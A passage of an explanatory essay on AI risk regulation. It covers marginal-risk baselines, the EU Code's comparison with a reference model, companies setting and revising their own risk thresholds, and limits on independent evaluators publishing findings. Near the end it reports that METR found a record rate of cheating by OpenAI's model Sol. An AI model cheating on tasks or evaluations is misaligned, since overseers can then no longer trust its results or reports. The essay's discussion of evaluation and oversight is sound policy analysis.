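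European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, and requires a new system to be at least as safe overall. This comparison is more reassuring for a new railway that replaces an old one than for a new AI model, which often adds to the models already available, especially if people have downloaded the older ones.

A company that includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline creates a worse problem. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 if neither of two companies releases its model, and 3 in 1,000 if at least one does. Each company expects the other to release, calculates that its own model will add no risk, and releases it. The risk triples, although both companies correctly reported a marginal risk of zero. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect others to.

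A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a world without frontier AI, would prevent the drift. But the first few models might use up the whole allowance, and a regulator would then have to decide whether later companies could release anything. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to estimate over time, because fewer attackers work without AI.

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer can avoid some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access after release, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must not create any materially different way for harm to occur. The developer must add a margin for measurement errors and for missing information about the reference model.

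The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code appeared. In either case, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. A comparison can therefore start from an older model that nobody assessed under the new rules. A full assessment protects better against a gradual rise in risk, provided that the assessors look at the total risk each time and not only at the latest increase.

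### Developers who set their own limits

Nearly all the thresholds in this field come from the companies that have to meet them, partly because developers know their models best, the technology changes quickly, and a regulator would need a lot of expertise to check a company's risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk limits now, but consider regulators ultimately the most legitimate ones to set them, since the public bears much of the harm.

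The economic argument against letting an oil company choose its own limit also applies to AI companies. An AI company can, in addition, change its rules when they become inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4, its next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed what the levels meant.

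A company that wrote its rules in 2023 would have learned a good deal by 2025, so revising them is not wrong in itself. But Anthropic announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections when there was no public definition of them, so outsiders could not judge how far the model was from needing more protection. The original commitment would have given them a way to do so.

Company limits are also hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers treat a threshold as a reason to stop development or withhold a model, while others use it to trigger a particular set of safeguards. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer.

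Under the European Commission's Code, developers choose their own risk tiers but must justify them to the AI Office. They must also record how and why they change their policies and, when they review those policies, report any failure to follow them. A company could still move a threshold, but it would have to record an explanation that officials could question.

Outside testers provide another check if they are free to publish. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve METR's post. The post reported Sol's record rate of cheating, so OpenAI evidently allowed some bad news, but readers can't tell whether it removed anything. Under the Code, a developer that gives independent evaluators access to a model after release normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days, provided the evaluators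 follow its rules for disclosing weaknesses.
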